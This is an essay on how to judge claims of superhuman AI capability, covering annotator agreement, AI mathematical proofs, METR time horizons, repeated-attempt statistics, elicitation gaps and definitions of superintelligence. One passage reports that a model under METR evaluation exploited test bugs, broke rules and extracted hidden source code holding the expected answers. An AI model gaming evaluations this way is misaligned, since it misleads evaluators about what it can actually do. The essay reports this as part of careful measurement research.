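The first figure in the second column counts each annotator as agreeing with himself, which makes it too high when there are few annotators. The estimate in brackets leaves out those self-agreements and is usually closer to the truth, but the proof doesn't guarantee it for a small group. The confidence scores use this estimate and allow for the limited number of sentences. SST's two-label test had 1,821 sentences against SNLI's 10,000, which is one reason its confidence score is much lower.

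To test their assumptions, Xu and colleagues generated 100 images of coloured shapes and asked ten people which colour and which shape was most common in each. The true answers were known because the computer had counted the objects. Both assumptions held. On shapes, for example, an annotator was right 54% of the time overall and 59% of the time when another annotator was also right.

The second assumption is much less safe for language models. Many of them are trained on labels from the same kind of people who wrote the answer key, so they may learn the same mistakes, and each shared mistake inflates the supposed minimum. The experiment with shapes couldn't reveal this problem, because its models were trained on computer-generated images and probably had no human errors to copy. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliable answers for each new task to test the assumptions.

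The method also uses a weak comparator, the average annotator, who may have been a rushed crowd worker. And it works only if each question has a single correct answer. Two people who disagree about whether a sentence is "positive" or "very positive" may both be right, but the formula would count their disagreement as evidence of human error.

Even when it works, the method can show that a model is superhuman but not by how much. A perfect model agrees with the combined label only as often as the label is right, so if the label is right 92% of the time, the model's certified minimum is 92%. A less accurate model that shares some of the label's mistakes can have a higher certified minimum, so improving a model may lower it.

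### Skill that nobody notices

An AI could therefore become much better than people without its score rising. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that this will happen in most fields, because the usual ways of evaluating AI rely on human judgement. He uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the best humans.

He asks readers to imagine evaluating chess programs, starting in 1970, by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked well for decades, because better programs would have made fewer moves that a grandmaster considered bad. It would have stopped working in the late 1990s, because the grandmasters' preferred moves were no longer always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless.

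Medicine may have the same problem. If an AI finds a cancer that no radiologist can see on the scan, the radiologists grading the AI will record a false alarm, and its score will fall for a correct finding.

Chess avoided this problem because programs can play each other. Manheim points out that people know from such games that engines took about a decade after Deep Blue to become wildly better than the best grandmasters. Head-to-head play works whenever the rules decide who won, as in games and many programming contests. It doesn't work for reading cancer scans, where two diagnostic systems can't play each other. Evaluators can ask people to choose between two systems' answers and turn the votes into ratings, but the ratings measure people's preferences, so the grandmaster problem returns.

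For scans, the best remedy is to wait for later diagnoses. Suppose radiologists clear 1,000 scans and an AI flags 20 of them. A year later, 12 of those 20 patients have diagnosable cancer, compared with five of the other 980. The AI clearly detected something the radiologists missed. A hospital could run this study mostly with records it already has, though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother.

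Judging an AI by patient outcomes is also difficult. If doctors act on its warning and remove a growth early, the cancer may never develop, and a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. Manheim's most worrying case is an AI that correctly recommends a drug doctors would consider dangerous for the patient. The doctors would refuse to prescribe it, so no outcome would show who was right. A randomised trial could settle the question, but an ethics committee would want some evidence before approving one. Developers would probably have to start with cases in which the AI and the doctors disagree only slightly.

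Manheim's conclusion seems too strong for "most" fields. People can often recognise an answer better than any they could have produced, such as a program that runs twice as fast or a lighter bridge that carries the same load. In such fields they would notice that the AI was better, though they might still misjudge by how much. His argument is much stronger for medical treatment, business strategy and other work where experts can veto an idea before anyone tries it.

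He made an exception for mathematics. He wrote that people would probably know AI was superhuman there when it could rigorously prove things humans could not.

### Mathematical results in 2026

An AI system's proof of a famous open problem is evidence of superhuman performance. It requires no human test group, because the comparison is with everyone who had already tried and failed. If a computer has checked the proof, the evidence doesn't depend on a human marker either.

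The best-known case is the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether smooth fluid motion can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A computer check covers only the statement written in Lean, so people still have to confirm that it is the right one. The invariant subspace problem, which Anthropic's model Claude settled in December 2026, shows why. In a finite-dimensional space, every linear transformation over the complex numbers keeps some line in place, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar is always true in an infinite-dimensional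 Hilbert space, where lengths and angles work much as they do in ordinary geometry. Claude constructed a transformation for which it is false.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that outside auditors rebuilt the proof from scratch and that it passed three separate proof checkers. The auditors also traced the Lean definitions to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, not just Banach spaces, which are a broader family. Humans had found counterexamples in other Banach spaces long before, so a proof about those would have been correct but not superhuman.

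The third case is how the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or grids of numbers, grows with *n*. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* recounts how researchers lowered the exponent to 2.807 in 1969 and gradually to 2.371. In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25. For matrices with a million rows, an exponent of 2.25 requires about a fifth as many operations as an exponent of 2.371 would, ignoring constant factors. Those factors may be large enough to make the method useless in practice.

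In November the model proved that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 2.25. The October result is therefore optimal in its exponent as well as superhuman. Few AI results outside games are known to be both, because showing optimality requires a proof that no better result is possible. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any limit above 2 than by the number. The Lean version of the proof covers only methods that never divide, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, while the paper also allows division.

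Something close to Manheim's worry came true even here. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but somebody still has to recognise that it is important. The November paper used an intermediate result about how large a circuit must be to check a list for duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, recognised it as an answer to a question open since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced it, and Zamir wasn't sure that anyone there had noticed.

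### Success rates and equal effort

These three results show that AI has done things no human had done, but not how often it succeeds. The Brighter Side of News's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that OpenAI tried its model on several open Millennium Prize problems and other hard questions, and announced the success on Navier–Stokes. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, across all the problems they attempted, and only about 130 billion were for Navier–Stokes.

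In October OpenAI released 719 papers with solutions to at least 372 long-standing open problems, according to Infobae's *El avance matemático de la IA empuja a la ciencia* (2026). The success rate depends on how many problems the model tried. Solving 372 would be a 93% success rate if it tried 400, but 9% if it tried 4,000. Xataka reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error.

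Repeated attempts at a single problem would also help, if researchers report them clearly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Mediafax writes that GPT-5.5 Pro later reproduced the result on its own "in eight attempts", which could mean that it succeeded in all eight attempts or in only one of them.

A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a mathematician deciding whether to give it a problem needs to know how often it succeeds.

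The comparison with humans wasn't at equal effort either. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's work, so cost may be a better measure of effort. An opinion piece, Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, puts the computing cost at $15 million to $20 million. At $100 an hour, that would pay 20 mathematicians for about four or five years.

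Nobody has run that comparison. Mathematicians have probably spent more than 100 working years on the problem since the 1930s, which suggests that the AI would win at equal cost, but this is a guess. El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026) reports that Spain's Royal Mathematical Society complained that outsiders can't work out how many human hours and how much computation were used, because the model isn't public. When AI companies reported scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisation could not validate how much computation the models had used or whether humans had helped.

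The fact that no human had solved the problem also doesn't show that no human could have. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster say they came close to a solution before OpenAI did, though they also had AI tools. The OpenAI agents built on an approach that other mathematicians had spent years developing. The comparison is still fair, because human mathematicians had the same literature, but the AI was ahead of people who were still working on the problem.

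### Solving and understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which contains a declaration he signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm the field.

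The medallists say solving famous problems became the proxy because a person's solution was a sure sign of new insights and methods, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. As with bar exams, a machine's success is weaker evidence of those other abilities.

So far, new insights seem scarce. Mathematicians told Infobae that OpenAI's hundreds of papers contained no surprising ideas or new lines of research. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on the Navier–Stokes problem, described the 166-page proof as a kind of Frankenstein's monster assembled from different pieces of research, and far from clear. Length can also be an obstacle. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* puts the solution at roughly 250,000 pages, which would take 34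 years to read at 20 pages a day.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, go further than the medallists. They distinguish logical proof from intelligible proof, which people can understand and use, and conclude that AI didn't really solve the Navier–Stokes problem because its proof was only logical. That seems too strong. The question was whether fluid motion can break down, and now people know that it can. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, has a better argument for caring about understanding, which is that answers are much less useful to people who lack it, because they can't work out which question they need answered.

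Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he replies that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for one person to fully absorb. A whole community may have to interpret what an AI produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

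Nguyen may turn out to be right about the future, but solving a problem and helping people understand it are still separate abilities. The 2026 results support a claim of superhuman performance at solving problems. Researchers have no accepted measure of how well an AI helps people understand them, but they could start by giving one group of graduate students an AI's proof and another group a human proof of a comparable theorem, then testing which group can use the method it read to prove something new.

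## Whether the capability is forecast, shown once, reliable or in use

A mathematician who wants help from OpenAI's agents needs to know how often they succeed and whether people outside the company can use them. A claim's *capability status* is what people have established about the capability by a given date.

| Status | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Forecast | a dated prediction, with the reasons for it |
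| Inferred | results on related tasks, and a reason to expect them to carry over |
| Shown under test | a success on the task itself, under recorded conditions |
| Repeated by others | a similar result from people independent of the developer |
| Reliable | a success rate above a stated threshold, over many tries and varied tasks |
| Available to users | a way for outsiders to get access, and the terms |
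| In use | records of people relying on the system for real work |

A system doesn't have to go through these stages in order. A company can sell a product before anyone else has tested it, and people can come to depend on one that often fails. Some claims therefore need two entries, such as "available, reliability unknown".

Outsiders can sometimes check a result they can't repeat. Anyone can run OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof through a proof checker, but outsiders can't have the same model find it again while the model is private. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a similar case. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw test results for unreleased models. Anthropic then cut from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A few people had seen those models' capabilities shown under test, but the public mostly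 had to trust METR's judgement.

Availability can also come in stages. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that a small group of organisations got access immediately, with paying ChatGPT users and other customers to follow over the next few days. A statement that the model has been available since September 3 is therefore true only for that first group.

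Status is separate from performance grade. If a company predicts that its robot will perform surgery better than every surgeon by 2030, the claimed grade is superhuman and the status is forecast. A robot vacuum cleaner misses corners that any adult would reach, yet many homes have one, so its grade is sub-human and its status is in use. The fact that millions of people use an AI system for a task is therefore weak evidence that it does the task better than they do, since they may use it because it is cheaper or available at any hour.

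### Performance and competence

The step from what a system did under test to what it can do is harder than it looks.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is how it behaves when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, babies seem to know that things fall, because they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in the air than at one in which it rests on a surface. They still drop their favourite toys because they can't control their hands very well.

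Some failures persist even when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone concludes that this result lets us be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

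Milliere and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction to language models, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations favour the right answer.

This distinction could be used to excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can blame the format or the prompt without ever testing their claim of hidden competence. Nim's case suggests that whoever blames a constraint should name it, and that somebody should then remove it and run the test again. If the model still fails, that constraint doesn't explain the failure.

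Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* relates the roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that, as with bar exams, one impressive success suggests many other abilities in a person but not in a machine. Firestone mostly warns against reading too much into a machine's failures, while Brooks argues that interpreting its successes takes at least as much care.

Firestone also wants to know whether machines think like people, but a machine doesn't have to think like a person to perform at a superhuman level. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that copying human patterns of error may even be counterproductive for tasks such as proving theorems.

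### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin's short account is that a capable system would reliably succeed when it "tries", which leaves open what trying means for a machine. In their full account, a model can do X if there are conditions, such as a certain prompt and certain settings, under which its output reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at doing X.

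"Trying" is only a label for that explanation and doesn't assume that the model wants anything. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test for trying. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant.

Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, but one following the instruction will still answer 57. In that case, the first answer was right by coincidence and isn't evidence that the model can add. Changing the questions can also expose a model that has memorised a benchmark, because it will do much worse on new questions of the same kind.

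The account splits a test score into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{tries})$$

The formula assumes that a model never succeeds without trying. Capability depends on the second factor, how often the model succeeds when it tries, but an ordinary score shows only the product of the two factors. A model that attempts half the questions and gets all of those right scores 50%, the same as a model that attempts all of them and gets half right.

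Harding and Sharadin discuss a difficult case for their own account, in which a developer trains a model so thoroughly against producing hate speech that no prompt can make it try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. As a possible repair, they suggest also requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success. For a language model, that means an output it has a realistic chance of producing.

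Which version is better probably depends on who is using it. A customer who wants a task done has no use for an ability that nothing can bring out. A safety evaluator should be more cautious, because the claim that no prompt can bring out an ability usually means only that nobody has found one yet.

### What one success or one failure proves

On this account, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions. Confirming a capability is therefore much easier than ruling it out, because nobody can try every prompt and every tool.

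One success proves that a system can produce that result in that set-up, but *Agentic Large Language Models* rightly warns that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity. How much one success proves depends on how plausible the other explanations are, usually luck, memory or cheating. A model that guesses the answer to a yes/no question has a 50% chance of being right. The chance of writing OpenAI's 166-page proof about fluid flow by picking words at random is so small that luck is not a serious explanation for it.

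Cheating has become a problem in measuring capability. METR (2026) tried in June to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on its software tasks. The model exploited bugs in the tests or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. Finding the answer in a hidden file is a way to get a high score, and possibly an impressive one, but it doesn't show that the model can do the programming.

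One failure rarely proves that a model lacks a capability, because failures have many other possible causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, random variation in the model's output, and software that misreads a correct answer. It treats a failed item as an observation that still needs explaining, and looks for weaknesses only in groups of similar items.

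Repeated failures still strengthen the evidence that a model lacks a capability. If several teams with different tools and good reasons to succeed have tried to get a model to do a task, and it has failed hundreds of times, it is sensible to conclude that it can't, at least until someone finds a better method.

### Repeated attempts

A system that succeeds on some tries and fails on others can look excellent or useless depending on how its developer counts. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then over *k* tries

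$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

For five tries this gives:

| Success rate per try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 95% |

A developer whose system succeeds 60% of the time could report that it solves 99% of tasks "within five attempts". A customer who needs five jobs in a row done correctly would get all five only 8% of the time.

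The 99% figure is useful when somebody can tell which attempt worked. This is easy for a formal proof, which a computer can check, and often easy for a program that has to pass a set of tests. A doctor given five different diagnoses still has to work out which one is right. An evaluator who quotes a best-of-five result should say who or what picked the best answer, and whether that method would be available outside the test.

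*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds to distinguish possible from reliable. If a model's chance of solving a task is below a tiny threshold ε, the task is effectively impossible for it. If the chance is above a much larger threshold δ, the model can solve the task reliably. In between are tasks that it sometimes solves by luck. The choice of δ should depend on how serious a failure would be. A δ of 80% may be fine for suggesting headlines but would be far too low for calculating drug doses.

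Establishing a high δ takes a lot of testing. A system has to succeed about 300 times in a row before an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 99%. Most announcements contain only a handful of good demonstrations, which is too few to show this.

Real attempts aren't independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

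Suppose the model solved a third of the tasks every time, a third never, and the remaining third half the time, for an overall success rate of 50%. Over five tries, it would solve 66% of the tasks at least once and 34% every time. If the tries were independent, each with a 50% chance of success, those figures would be 97% and 3%. Retrying therefore helps much less than independence would suggest, but a task the model has solved several times is more likely to be solved again than the overall rate implies. A user can benefit from finding out which tasks are in which third.

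### METR's time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, is the best-known attempt to include reliability in a measure of capability. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the AI on every task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

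where *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8.

The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as about 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Those numbers imply a *k* of about 0.58, and extending the curve would put the 95% horizon at about two minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates, because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

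Part of the gap may come from the method. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, *h* and *k*, so a few extra successes on very long tasks flatten the whole curve. That can lower the 80% horizon even if the model did no worse on short tasks. This may have happened here, because the 27-minute figure was about the same as for older models.

These figures are from December 2025, and newer models have much longer horizons. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, and METR called measurements above that level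 unreliable with the same set of tasks. On this evidence, a claim that a model can do 60-hour tasks would have been an inference.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. This is a fair complaint about how people read the graph, though it is less fair to METR, which also publishes figures for 80% success and finds that they have grown at a similar rate. But even 80% is low for many jobs, since an employee who got one task in five wrong would need a lot of supervision.

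Neither horizon shows that an AI is better than people. METR usually calculates a task's length by averaging the times of successful human attempts, so the length doesn't reflect how often experts failed. An AI that completes a five-hour task 50% of the time is ahead of experts who complete it 40% of the time but far behind experts who nearly always complete it, and its horizon is the same in both cases. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) stated in January that it had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

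### Elicitation, and how often researchers get it wrong

*Elicitation* is the work an evaluator does to bring out what a model can do, including writing prompts, providing tools, training the model further and giving it a computing budget. METR, for example, first tries different supporting software on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, then runs the real test. If an evaluator skips this work, a model may fail mainly because the evaluator made too little effort to bring out its ability.

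Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic research for this problem. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers, for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 matches, they kept 18,574 that evaluated a model in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

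The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of the others. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates tend to be too late, or researchers careful enough to report a date also tend to use newer models. The direction of the finding holds either way, but 10.45 points is probably best treated as an upper figure.

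The findings on reporting are worse, and they don't depend on those dates. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A reader could easily conclude that AI can't diagnose patients when the study had tested a small, cheap model without reasoning, tools or web search.

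Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. If nine handicaps each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects multiply, the model keeps only 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor use this as an illustration and warn that in practice one setting can partly make up for another.

The audit didn't include rerunning any of the evaluations, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would have been successes with a better model or set-up. Some certainly would have been. On Microsoft's diagnosis cases, o3 did so much better than GPT-4o that a study of GPT-4o alone would have badly understated what AI could do. The audit is good evidence that readers can learn little about what AI can't do now from a published failure unless the report names the model, the date and the settings.

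Human performance also depends on elicitation. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that human participants often get instructions and practice trials while models get only the question, which makes the models look worse. Some of the SuperGLUE baselines had the opposite problem, because they relied on underpaid crowd workers, which made the models look better.

### Lacking a skill and declining to use it

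In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%.

A lower score could come from less skill or from more refusals. If the model attempts every task and succeeds on 81% of them, it has lost some ability. If it declines about 10.5% of the tasks and succeeds on 90.5% of the rest, the score is again 81%, but the ability is intact:

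$$0.895 \times 0.905 \approx 0.81$$

Moonshot changed what the model learned, so a loss of skill seems the more likely explanation. An evaluator could check by reading the transcripts and counting how often the model attempted the task, or by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, presumably for this purpose.

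The difference matters most for models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Training a model to refuse mostly lowers how often it tries, and a little further training can undo that. Knowledge the model never learned is harder to add because somebody has to supply it, though a determined user could provide some in a prompt or through web search.

Moonshot's filtering left the model with plenty of skill, removing only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model. A model that scores 81% is still far more capable than one that scores 33%. Hacking relies heavily on general programming ability, which is probably why removing the material on attacks didn't do more.

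### Whether real use should be required

One of the six principles in the "Levels of AGI" paper is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", which means that a system should qualify for a level once somebody demonstrates that it can do the tasks. Morris and colleagues argue that requiring deployment would bring in obstacles unrelated to the technology, such as laws, social attitudes, and ethical and safety concerns. For example, banning an AI from prescribing drugs would not make it worse at choosing them.

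This seems right as a definition of capability, but adoption also depends on price and trust. Faster, Please! discusses Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour result in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, whose title describes a gap between what systems can do and what companies will let them do.

Some argue for demanding evidence from real use because demonstrations have often made AI systems look more capable than they are. METR describes its own tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, since they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be marked by a computer. It found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic marking. The November update included tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon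 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the actual work of Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index.

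Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. At 80% success, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These records are valuable, but they have their own bias. As models improve, people probably give them harder and vaguer jobs, which would hold down the measured success rate. In other settings the bias could raise the measured rate, because people soon stop giving an AI tasks it keeps getting wrong.

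Hong's test suggests a way to keep the principle and still answer the objection, because it used real work but didn't depend on anyone having adopted the models. In another principle, Morris and colleagues similarly call for tasks that resemble what people value in the real world, even if those tasks are harder to score automatically. A claim that an AI is better than accountants at preparing tax returns should therefore require a test on real returns, including the missing receipts and confused clients, but not evidence that clients have switched from accountants to the AI.

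A claim that the AI is *reliable* at tax returns needs different evidence, because rare failures that may not appear in a test of 200 returns will appear in 200,000. The best evidence is records from use, if they include the returns the AI got wrong or passed to a person, and the error rate of accountants on similar returns.

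## Why superhuman results on some axes do not establish general superintelligence

An AI that is reliably better than accountants at preparing tax returns may still be very bad at calming an angry client. Nobody would call a tax program superintelligent. People use the word more often when discussing systems such as Claude Fable 5.2, which do several hard things very well, and they use it in very different ways.

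### Definitions of superintelligence

In 1965, I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea from Good to Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the best-known definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

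Bostrom's sentence doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform. Genewein and colleagues choose large groups of experts limited to the technology of 2010. A superintelligence has to outperform the best such a group could achieve, whether through its strongest member or through many people working together. It has to do so on virtually all tasks of human interest, so Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude single-domain systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

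| Definition | Which tasks | Which humans | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | all intellectual activities | anyone, however clever | far |
| Bostrom | virtually all domains of interest | humans in general | greatly |
| "Levels of AGI" | most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | every individual | any margin |
| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | large groups of experts | reliably ahead, and perhaps ten times faster |

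All four definitions require breadth. They differ more on how well a system must perform. Genewein and colleagues consider the borderline case of a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks but never exceeds them. They think this would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and their own definition. That seems reasonable, because no person is an expert in surgery, contract law and number theory at once. However, such a system would not be superhuman on any single axis when compared with specialists on that axis.

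Other people use the word more loosely. Microsoft presented its diagnostic system as a step towards "medical superintelligence", which limits the word to one field, although Bostrom's definition requires breadth. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of September 29, 2026 went further and told American federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", without changing the legal definition of AI. An official document that uses the term may therefore refer to any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot.

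### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among Genewein's co-authors, proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that doesn't mention humans at all:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that acts.
- μ is an environment, meaning a small world with its own rules and a reward for doing well in it. Chess against a particular opponent is one example.
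- *E* is the set of all computable environments, which covers everything a computer program could simulate.
- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2 to the power of −*K*(μ) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

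The score is a weighted average of performance, much like the score for a task class, but it covers all computable tasks and weights them by their simplicity rather than by weights an evaluator chooses.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that is perfect in the 10-bit environment and earns nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. An agent that earns half the available reward in all three would score about 0.19. Perfect performance on one axis adds at most that axis's weight to the score, and the weight is tiny for anything as complicated as chess.

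Nobody can calculate the real score, because the list of environments is infinite and no general method can find the shortest program for each. The length of that program also depends on the programming language. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, is incomputable too, so real systems can only approximate it.

Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They use it to support their view of intelligence as a continuum, on which AGI and superintelligence are far apart but have no exact thresholds. They also mention restricting the tasks to those of current and future human interest, which brings the measure much closer to Bostrom's definition. Some such restriction seems necessary in practice, because the original weights favour very simple environments. Medicine and law are so complicated that a system could improve enormously at both with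 almost no change in its score.

### From some axes to virtually all

Let *S* with the subscript *k* stand for performance on axis *k*. The two claims are then:

$$\text{superhuman on some axes:} \quad S_k(\text{AI}) > S_k(\text{human}) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

$$\text{general superintelligence:} \quad S_k(\text{AI}) \gg S_k(\text{human}) \ \text{ for nearly every } k$$

General superintelligence implies superhuman performance on some axes, but the reverse doesn't follow. Stockfish, for example, is superhuman only at chess. Being superhuman on many axes doesn't establish general superintelligence either. If 200 axes matter and an AI is superhuman on 50 of them, it could still perform at any level on the other 150.

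Few people make this mistake outright. A more tempting argument treats success on one axis as strong evidence about the others:

1. This AI is far better than people at mathematics.
2. People who are very good at mathematics tend to be good at other intellectual work.
3. Abilities go together in AI in the same way as they do in people.
4. Therefore, this AI is probably far better than people at other intellectual work.

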